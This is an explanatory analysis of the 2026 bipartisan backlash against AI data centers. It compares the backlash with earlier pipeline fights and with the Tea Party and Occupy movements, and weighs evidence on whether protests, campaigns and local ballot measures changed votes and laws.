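The Keystone XL pipeline would have carried oil from Alberta, Canada, to Nebraska. Ranchers along the route, many of them Republicans, feared leaks into the Ogallala Aquifer and resented a foreign company's threat to use eminent domain on their land. They worked with Native tribes and with environmentalists whose main concern was climate change. In 2014 ranchers and tribal members camped together on the National Mall in Washington as the Cowboy and Indian Alliance.

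The alliance against the Keystone XL pipeline won and lost several times. Nebraska's Republican governor, Dave Heineman, opposed the original route in 2011 but approved a revised one in 2013. President Obama rejected the pipeline in 2015, Trump revived it in 2017, and President Biden revoked its permit in 2021, after which the company abandoned it. The alliance helped to delay the project long enough for a sympathetic president to stop it. National Republican leaders supported the pipeline throughout, but the ranchers who opposed it stayed in the party, and Nebraska remained a Republican state.

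Some of the same organizers later opposed a plan by Summit Carbon Solutions to pipe carbon dioxide from ethanol plants in Iowa, South Dakota and three other states to underground storage in North Dakota. Environmentalists and conservative landowners were allies against the pipeline, but for different reasons. Many environmentalists thought it would do too little for the climate and would prolong the use of ethanol and fossil fuels. The landowners objected to eminent domain, and some conservatives also disliked the federal tax credits behind the project or opposed it because it was a climate project.

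South Dakota's pipeline opponents won more than any other group described here. In 2024 more than a dozen Republican legislators lost their primaries, several after the pipeline had become a major issue. That November voters rejected a law that opponents said would weaken county control over pipelines. In March 2025 Governor Larry Rhoden, a Republican, signed a law barring eminent domain for carbon dioxide pipelines. The company can still build if every landowner on the route agrees. Iowa's legislature also passed restrictions in 2025, but Governor Kim Reynolds, another Republican, vetoed them.

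South Dakota's conservatives changed the law by replacing Republicans with other Republicans. They did not need to vote for Democrats, and doing so would have achieved less in a state with so few Democratic legislators. Opponents of data centers in heavily Republican places could do the same, and their success would then be weak evidence of an alliance between left and right.

### Why wind and solar farms split the parties

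Wind and solar farms provoke many of the same complaints as data centers. Neighbors object to the loss of farmland and rural views, to noise, and to outside companies that sign deals before residents hear about them. Yet these disputes have increasingly divided the parties. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Republicans who favored more solar farms fell from 84% in 2020 to 64% in 2024, and the share who favored more wind farms fell from 75% to 56%. About nine in ten Democrats continued to support both.

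In 2021 Ohio's Republican legislature let counties keep large wind and solar farms out of designated areas, but gave them no similar power over oil and gas wells. Local control was therefore probably not the legislature's only concern.

One likely reason is that wind and solar power had become symbols of climate policy. Democrats had a strong reason to want the projects built, and Trump and other Republican leaders attacked them, so people had a cue from their party before any developer arrived. Eminent domain also matters. A wind company normally leases land from farmers who want the money, so a conservative can defend the project on property-rights grounds. In Kelo and the pipeline disputes, a private company was using the state's power to take property against owners who refused.

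These tendencies have exceptions. The Democratic senator Edward Kennedy and the Republican donor William Koch both opposed Cape Wind, a wind farm planned off Massachusetts. Kennedy's family home and Koch's estate were near the proposed site, which may help explain why party mattered less.

As with wind farms, the landowner is usually willing to sell to a data center, so conservatives will find it harder to agree on a property-rights objection than they did in Kelo or South Dakota. But many Democratic voters wanted wind farms, while Democrats oppose data centers even more than Republicans do. Trump's support for data centers has given Republicans a partisan reason to accept them, as his support for Keystone did. A left-right alliance could survive that pressure, as Nebraska's did, but it would probably work best on local projects and state laws.

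### Comparisons with the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street

Kremer announced the day of protest "in the spirit of the Tea Party", according to TechRadar's *US conservatives organize nationwide day of protest*. The Tea Party began after the government responded to the 2008 financial crisis with bank bailouts and a large spending program. In February 2009 Rick Santelli, an editor at the business channel CNBC, attacked a plan to help people refinance their mortgages and called for a "Chicago Tea Party". Small protests followed, then hundreds of rallies on April 15, the deadline for filing income taxes.

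Kremer's comparison fits in one respect because activists in both campaigns were angry at politicians of both parties. But in 2009 Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so most of the movement's anger also helped the Republican Party. In 2026 Kremer was asking conservatives to oppose something a Republican president wanted.

The Tea Party was also not an alliance of left and right. It moved the Republican Party further to the right. If the data center protests followed the same course, they would produce a new conservative faction rather than the outcome Heffernan hoped for in The New Republic.

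Heffernan argued that the Kenilworth rally also recalled Occupy Wall Street. Occupy began in September 2011 with a camp in a park near Wall Street, and similar camps soon appeared elsewhere. Rhizome's *Occupy the Internet* put the number of cities with camps at over a thousand in the first month, but gave no source, so the figure is only a rough guide. Police cleared the original camp that November. Occupy denounced the richest "1 percent" and the influence of money on politics, but ran no candidates of its own.

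As The New Republic points out, the Tea Party and Occupy both opposed the bank bailouts and corporate influence on politics. They still stayed largely apart. The Tea Party mostly blamed government and wanted less of it, while Occupy mostly blamed banks and the rich. The left also doubted that the Tea Party was genuine. An opinion article from Common Dreams (2011) called it "a fabricated entity", much as critics have called Humans First astroturf. So Heffernan's precedent shows that two groups can share an enemy for years without joining forces. Atlanta's Green Tea Coalition is a better example for her, because it brought members of both movements together.

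### April 15, 2009, and July 18, 2026

The Tea Party's first national day of protest was far larger than the July 2026 day of protest against data centers. The 2009 numbers in the table come from *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013), which combined estimates from the Tea Party, The New York Times and a research institute critical of the movement.

| | April 15, 2009 | July 18, 2026 |
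|---|---|---|
| Events | Rallies in 542 counties | 142 rallies, by the usual count |
| Total attendance | 440,000 to 810,000 | No count; perhaps 1,700 to 7,100 |
| Typical crowd | Average of 815 per county with a rally | About 12 to 50 where reporters gave a figure |
| Media backing | Fox News promoted the rallies, and its hosts broadcast from several | News coverage, but no known promotion by a television network |
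| Organized support | Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks, both established national groups | Humans First, a new group with a start-up loan from CAIS |

The July attendance range is a rough extrapolation, but even if the true total was five times its top figure, the 2009 rallies drew at least 12 times as many people. The number of events differed much less, so the 2009 rallies stand out mainly for their larger crowds.

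The Tea Party's advantages may explain part of this. Fox News could tell millions of sympathetic viewers where to go, and the national groups already had staff and mailing lists. Steidler complained that Humans First had received "fawning press coverage" from outlets including Axios and Reuters, but reporting on a protest is different from urging an audience to attend. In Charles Town he saw a German television crew and apparently no other press.

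### What rain revealed about the 2009 rallies

It is hard to know whether protests change votes. A county with a large Tea Party rally probably had many angry conservatives already, and they might have voted Republican without it. Madestam and colleagues used rain to address this problem. Rain keeps some people at home, but whether it rained in a county on April 15, 2009, should have had nothing to do with the county's politics.

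They compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that did not. They adjusted for each county's usual chance of rain in April, its population, its economy and its earlier election results. The rainy and dry counties had voted similarly in 2008, which supports the comparison.

Rain reduced attendance at the rallies by about half, and it also reduced Republican votes in the House elections of November 2010, more than 18 months later. In a county of 100,000 people, rain meant about 82 fewer protesters and 1,040 fewer Republican votes. The study estimates a loss of 12.6 Republican votes for each missing protester, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have worked mainly by getting more Republican voters to the polls.

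The rallies probably had this effect by helping people organize. Dry counties had about 13% more local Tea Party organizers in 2010 and much larger rallies that year. People there also gave more money to the political committee of Tea Party Express, a group Kremer later chaired. Members of Congress from dry districts cast roughly one more conservative vote out of 24 in 2010. Applying the estimate to the whole country, Madestam and colleagues calculated that the rallies produced 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes. They warned that this calculation was rough, and that the total would be much smaller at the low end of the margin of error.

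The method assumes that rain affected votes only by reducing attendance. But rain could also have made the rallies less inspiring for those who came, or less attractive to reporters. In that case, the study would still show that successful rallies mattered, but 12.6 would not be the effect of one more person attending. More broadly, Mellon (2025) reviewed 289 studies in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, identified 194 potential ways for weather to distort this kind of research, and found that plausible distortions could overturn many published results.

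Madestam and colleagues had tested for some of these problems by repeating their analysis with rain on 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008. If April rain affected votes for reasons unrelated to the protests, those days should have given similar results. Few did, but 9% of them showed an effect on the Republican vote at least as large, in either direction, as the effect of rain on the day of the protests. Chance is therefore a more plausible explanation than the study's main results suggest. The evidence that rain reduced attendance is much stronger, because only 1% of the other days showed so large an effect.

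### What the study can say about small rallies

Multiplying 12.6 votes by the number of people who protested in July 2026 would give between about 21,000 and 89,000 votes, or 50 to 200 in each congressional district, which would matter only in extremely close races.

But there are good reasons not to rely on this. The study measured the effect of changes in the size of crowds that were often in the hundreds, so we can't infer from it whether a crowd of 12 has any effect. The 2009 rallies also had an obvious beneficiary in the Republican Party. People who left the July rallies determined to vote against data centers might choose a Democrat in one district and a Republican in another, and those votes would cancel out in the national total.

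The way the 2009 rallies worked may be a better guide than the number. Many Tea Party groups began when strangers met at a rally and kept meeting. Kenilworth already had an active group, so July 18 probably added little organization there. In Tyler, where Cardona had never organized anything before, even a dozen people could start a new group. Small groups also matter more in small elections. Nobody has tested whether the 2009 figure applies to a town council race, but if it did, 12 protesters would bring about 150 votes, which could easily decide the race.

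Later research gives less reason to expect an effect. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), Gethin and Pons studied 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022. They found that protests caused a surge of online activity but had minimal effects on opinions, votes and legislation, except for the Black Lives Matter movement after the murder of George Floyd. Size alone can't explain this exception, since the 2017 Women's March drew more than four million people and had no such effect. All 14 waves were liberal, and even the smallest, with fewer than 30,000 recorded participants, were probably much larger than the July 18 protests.

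Both studies may be right, because most protests could have little effect while a few, including the Tea Party's, have a large one. *Do Protests Work?*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance that protests work in some contexts at 90%. Its author, who discloses a donation to a group that organizes protests, considers the Tea Party study one of the best available. But researchers are more likely to study movements that became famous. Gethin and Pons included every major protest wave they could identify, so their results are a better guide to what an ordinary day of protest achieves.

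## Did the shared opposition change votes or laws after July?

Candidates in both parties turned against data centers in the months after the protests, and in November voters backed restrictions in nearly every local vote on the subject. State governments had taken only a few new measures by then. There is much less evidence that Republicans voted for Democrats because of the issue. Little besides timing connects these changes to the July 18 protests, since they had all begun earlier in the year.

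### What politicians said before and after July 18

Lawmakers in at least 11 states had proposed restrictions or bans by April, according to Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026). In Festus, Missouri, council members who had supported a $6 billion project lost their seats to candidates who campaigned against it, Liberty Nation's *Voters Turn on Lawmakers Who Back Data Centers as Midterms Loom* reported. In early June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that more Republican candidates were responding to grassroots anger. They included Vivek Ramaswamy, the party's candidate for governor of Ohio, and Senator Jon Husted, who was defending his seat there. Both had backed data centers but were now worried about how much electricity the centers used.

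Candidates went further after July, according to *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In August, Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for Senate in Michigan, endorsed a one-year moratorium. Representative Tom Barrett, another Michigan Republican, campaigned with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who warned that a broad moratorium would be dangerous. The next day, Barrett began airing an advertisement saying he had defied his own party by voting against tax money for data centers.

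In Wisconsin, a Republican pushed a Democrat toward a stricter position. By August, Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor, wanted to repeal tax breaks for data centers, which he had called "exciting new technology" a few months earlier. He was also calling his opponent "Data Center David Crowley". Crowley, who opposed a moratorium, had narrowly won the Democratic nomination over a democratic socialist who demanded one. According to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report, Crowley changed his mind under pressure from Tiffany and then won.

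Moratoriums did not become a purely Democratic cause that summer. Rogers and Ramaswamy also called for one in August. Their policy was stricter than Kremer's, since she had refused to support New York's moratorium. The issue also divided Democrats, because some progressive voters judged candidates by whether they supported a moratorium, as McDowell News reported in *Data center issue splits Dems ahead of midterms*.

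It is hard to tell whether the July 18 protests influenced these changes. Ramaswamy said he was responding to concerns he heard from people across Ohio. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who had been proud of a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025, said he had heard Pennsylvanians "loud and clear". The protests may have contributed to what they heard, but so did council meetings, polls and electricity bills.

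Television advertising was a much larger influence than the rallies, at least in scale. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact cited by ABC News. Even without the protests, Republicans had reason to expect their opponents to raise the subject.

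### Byron Donalds in Florida

Florida had the clearest conflict between a Republican candidate's backers and the voters he needed. Representative Byron Donalds had Trump's endorsement and money from AI companies, and some of the Trump supporters who rallied in Spring Hill were angry with him about the money.

Donalds began to change his message before the July protests. In June he ran an advertisement saying that Floridians would not have to pay for AI data centers if he became governor, according to Commander's *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor* (2026). He spent more than $2 million on the advertisement and said his position agreed with that of Trump, whose administration had asked the companies to pay for their own power. That let him respond to anger about electricity bills without breaking with the president.

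His Republican rivals attacked him anyway. WUWF's *Donalds, Jolly win governor primaries, will face off in general election* (2026) reported that Lieutenant Governor Jay Collins and Paul Renner, a former speaker of the state House, accused him of favoring data center construction. A third rival, James Fishback, complained on his campaign website that data centers were "being forced on our communities", language close to that of Humans First. Ballotpedia quoted the passage in its guide to the primary.

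The attacks did little visible damage. On August 18 Donalds won the primary against ten other Republicans with 47.8% of the votes counted that night, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Donalds claims GOP primary victory in gubernatorial race* (2026). That was about what polls had indicated for months. More than half of the voters chose one of his opponents, but they could have had many reasons. Donalds also had far more money than any other candidate.

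That month, at an event in Naples, Florida, Donalds brought up data centers without being asked. He acknowledged he had seen the polling, defended AI as important to the country, and said of the buildings, "I don't want it near your home." His Democratic opponent, the former Republican congressman David Jolly, wanted a one-year moratorium. Donalds wanted construction to continue, but said local communities should decide and developers should pay the utility costs. Apart from his support for the industry, his position was close to what Humans First was asking for.

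Donalds won narrowly in November, leading 50.1% to 48.7% when the Associated Press called the race (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*). Governor DeSantis had won reelection by about 20 points in 2022, and Trump had carried Florida by 13.1 points in 2024.

Data centers may have lost Donalds some votes, but the fall from 13.1 points to 1.4 does not show how many. Republicans lost ground across the country that day, and Cameron and Commander describe his closeness to Trump as one of his hardest problems. By September his campaign had removed pictures of the president from its website. Forecasters also gave him a fairly steady lead of about four points throughout the race, so months of argument over data centers did not obviously move many voters. *Florida stays red* (Payne 2026) attributes his survival to a fundraising advantage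 of more than $150 million, which helped him overcome anger about prices and corruption.

A comparison with Senator Ashley Moody, another Republican who won on the same ballot, would be more informative. If Donalds ran well behind her in counties with a disputed data center but about even with her elsewhere, data centers would be a plausible reason for the gap. No such comparison has been found. The woman in Spring Hill had threatened to vote for a Democrat if Donalds became the nominee, but it is not known whether she did.

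After the election Donalds repeated his promise: "If a local community says no data center, then no data center." The promise could apply in Auburndale, in central Florida, where a developer wants to turn two warehouses on a 75-acre site into a data center that would need about 350 megawatts at first and perhaps 700 later. Hundreds of people came to a city commission meeting on November 16, and most seemed to oppose the plan.

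However, the city had approved industrial uses for the site in December 2023 that allow a data center. Auburndale is considering a one-year moratorium, but the project would be exempt. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Commander that the owners might sue if officials tried to stop it now. It is unclear from Donalds's promise whether a community has said no when its residents object to something its government has already allowed. Fishback has asked Donalds to oppose the project and use the governor's powers against it.

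### The governor's race in Ohio

Ohio's Republican and Democratic candidates both came to support a moratorium. In July the Democrat, Amy Acton, proposed a "conditional moratorium" and said that Ohio could not trust her Republican opponent, Ramaswamy, to protect communities from "his fellow big-tech billionaires". *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) reported that Ramaswamy answered in early August with an "Ohioans-first data center pledge", which called for new legislation and a halt to construction until it passed. He also wanted data center companies to pay nearby residents' power bills.

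Ramaswamy said that voters mentioned data centers to him more than anything except property taxes. He had made a fortune in business and was running with Trump's party, so the pledge is good evidence that he thought the subject was dangerous to ignore. The pledge came less than three weeks after the protests, but it also came soon after Acton's attack, which explains it more directly.

Democrats won the governorship after a long period of Republican control. Both candidates favored a pause, so a voter who cared only about stopping construction had no obvious reason to switch parties unless they doubted Ramaswamy's sincerity.

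Republican strategists thought the issue was losing them votes in Ohio's Senate race. In August the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, wrote in a memo that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Husted's Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, had spent millions of dollars on advertisements about them. In the same memo, the committee asked the AI industry to pay for an advertising campaign, so it had a reason to exaggerate the danger.

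### Georgia's utility regulators

In Georgia, Kremer's home state, voters changed who sets electricity rates. The five-member Public Service Commission, which regulates Georgia Power, had been under Republican control for about thirty years. The Green Tea Coalition lobbied the commission in 2013.

Democrats took two of the seats in special elections in 2025, when data centers' effect on utility bills was a major issue. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that they kept both in November 2026 and won a third, which gave them a majority. The state's voters also elected a Democratic governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had called for a pause in data center construction.

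The regulators' races come closer to a vote on data centers than a governor's race does, because the commission deals mostly with utilities and their costs. But the first two seats changed hands months before CAIS staff set up Humans First. The third continued a trend that began without the group, in a year when Democrats were also winning other offices in Georgia.

### The Humans First bus tour

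In September Humans First organized an "AI Data Center Revolt" bus tour of important midterm states. Talcott expected it to cause more trouble for Republicans in close races, who were already caught between Trump's support for data centers and their voters' opposition. The Republican National Committee member who "breaks with Trump" in the headline of Talcott's article is Kremer, a long-standing critic, so the headline does not describe a new revolt inside the party's governing body.

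Kremer's tour might have persuaded conservatives to punish Republican candidates, or it might have frightened the candidates into changing their positions and kept those conservatives loyal. The second result would be much better for a Republican committee member, and it would look like party unity rather than an alliance with the left.

No published analysis compares the places the bus visited with similar places it did not visit. Such a comparison would be difficult even with a full list of stops, because the parties were already spending heavily on advertisements in the states on the tour.

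### Local votes on data centers

The clearest results in November came from local ballots. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 local measures in 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46. It received 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, and its median share per measure was about 77%.

Other counts differ slightly. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), while Ruddock wrote of direct votes in 13 states. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported two defeats for the restricting side instead of one. Some of these differences may come from how people count a town with several questions on its ballot, such as Wilmington, Ohio. In every count, data centers lost almost everywhere.

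The council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings to a vote, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn them, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. A similar majority in Ashville, Ohio, overturned the village's agreement for two data centers and a gas plant. About 88% of voters in Morgan County, Illinois, chose restrictions, as did 83% in Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, where some ballots were still uncounted.

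Measures like these reach the ballot mostly where people are already upset, so the 73% doesn't measure national opinion. But it does imply that many Republicans voted for restrictions. If half the voters in a town are Republicans, a 77% result requires at least 54% of them to vote with the majority, even if everyone else does.

The only defeat Lundry recorded was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. The rule offered the hearing that people who complain of having "no say" would want, but it did not contain the words "data center" and also covered other industries. Restrictions that left those words off the ballot averaged 64% support across nine measures, against 76% across the other 38. Bans on data centers of any size averaged 78%, so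 many voters were evidently willing to go much further than requiring reviews and hearings.

Some of the campaigns behind the measures brought together people from both parties. Ruddock describes Conserve Ohio as a bipartisan grassroots movement. It supported charter amendments against very large data centers in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. A petition drive is better evidence of cooperation than a mixed crowd at a rally, because it requires people to agree on a text and work together for weeks. Neither Ruddock nor Lundry credits Humans First with any of the measures.

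### Did Republicans vote for Democrats?

A Republican could vote against a data center and for every Republican candidate on the same ballot. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports the network's exit polls, found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

CBS News also reported that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, and concluded that the opposition had benefited the party. That may be true, but most opponents could have backed Democrats even if nobody had switched parties. Suppose 80 of 100 Democrats and 60 of 100 Republicans oppose data centers. If they all vote for their own party, Democratic candidates get 80 of the 140 opponents' votes, or 57%. To find out whether the issue changed votes, a pollster would have to identify opponents who had switched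 from voting Republican and ask them why.

More than half of voters in the exit polls called data centers a major factor, but only 3% named them as the country's most important issue in an October NBC poll cited by Reason. Both results can be true if people who worried about data centers named the cost of living as their main concern. Lundry similarly called the election an "affordability election" in which data centers were the part of the problem that voters could see.

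The Conversation's *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026) attributes part of the Democrats' win to the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground races. The poll came from Climate Power, an advocacy group that wants candidates to believe Democrats have this advantage. Even if the number is right, people can prefer a party on one issue without changing their vote because of it.

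Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, mentions a social media post with evidence against the idea. In the post's comparison, Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Reason attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which left Democrats with little to distinguish them. Democrats may also have used the subject most in places where they expected to struggle. Neither explanation has been tested.

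Texas offers the most interesting hint of Republicans crossing over. Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat elected agriculture commissioner there since 1986. He told the Associated Press that his promise to fight data centers had been critical, because ranchers everywhere feared for their water. But a winner's account of his own victory is weak evidence, and Democrats also won the Texas races for governor and senator that day. Tucker's explanation would be much more convincing if he ran well ahead of those candidates in ranching counties.

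### Orders and laws since July

The best-known state measures of the summer were actions by governors, not laws. The table includes the Loudoun County pause in Virginia and, for comparison, New York's order, which came before the protests.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 14 | New York | Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat | Paused certain state permits for large data centers |
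| August | Texas | Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican | Ordered an audit of data centers seeking permits before they could go ahead |
| August 18 | Pennsylvania | Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat | Signed an order imposing restrictions on developers |
| September | Loudoun County, Virginia | County board | Paused its own decisions on data centers for 12 months |
| November 3 | 10 states | Local voters | Chose restrictions in 46 of 47 votes |

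Ten of the 47 local measures were advisory, so at most 36 of the victories changed a rule or overturned a decision.

Abbott and Shapiro were both running for reelection when they acted. Less than a year earlier, Abbott had boasted that Texas was the center of AI development. His audit amounted to a pause in new grid approvals, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Build American AI, an industry-backed group, still praised his approach because it made companies pay for what they used. Voters replaced him with Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had demanded a full moratorium, perhaps because they were less impressed with his approach or perhaps for other reasons.

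New York's pause should run until about July 2027 unless the state finishes its review sooner. The state's final rules will matter more than the pause because they will apply to whatever gets built afterward. Axios reported in April that a bill to stop construction in Maine until November 2027 was expected to become law, but New York acted first, three months later. Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause.

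More laws will probably follow in 2027. Data Center Watch examined 34 winning candidates for governor and found that 32 supported stronger regulation, including 12 who favored bans or moratoriums. Democrats gained full control of the state government in five more states, including Michigan and Pennsylvania. They could pass restrictions in such states without Republican votes, so new laws there would be weak evidence of cooperation between the parties, even if voters in both wanted them.

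OpenAI responded to the election two days later by publishing a list of commitments to the communities where it builds and asking officials for clear rules. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition warned that moratoriums would cost communities tax revenue, but he expected the winners to try to keep their promises. Political committees allied with the industry spent millions on the midterms but have gained little so far, and Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reported that Trump's "data center dividend" appeared to have backfired.

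### Calling the opposition left-wing

Some conservative writers kept trying to persuade Republicans that the opposition was a left-wing cause. Curtis argued this in Townhall five days after the protests, and the Washington Examiner linked the movement to pro-Palestinian activism in late August.

Some national Republican leaders defended the industry. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, described Trump coming to its aid as opposition spread. Johnson argued against a broad moratorium, but he accepted that communities had real concerns and did not dismiss the people who wanted a moratorium as leftists.

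Republican candidates in close races mostly did the opposite of what Curtis wanted. Tiffany attacked Crowley for being too friendly to data centers. In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity ran an advertisement blaming Shapiro for "data centers in our backyards", and Shapiro called her their "number one fan". Candidates who claimed to oppose data centers more strongly than their rivals could hardly tell voters that such opposition was a left-wing cause.
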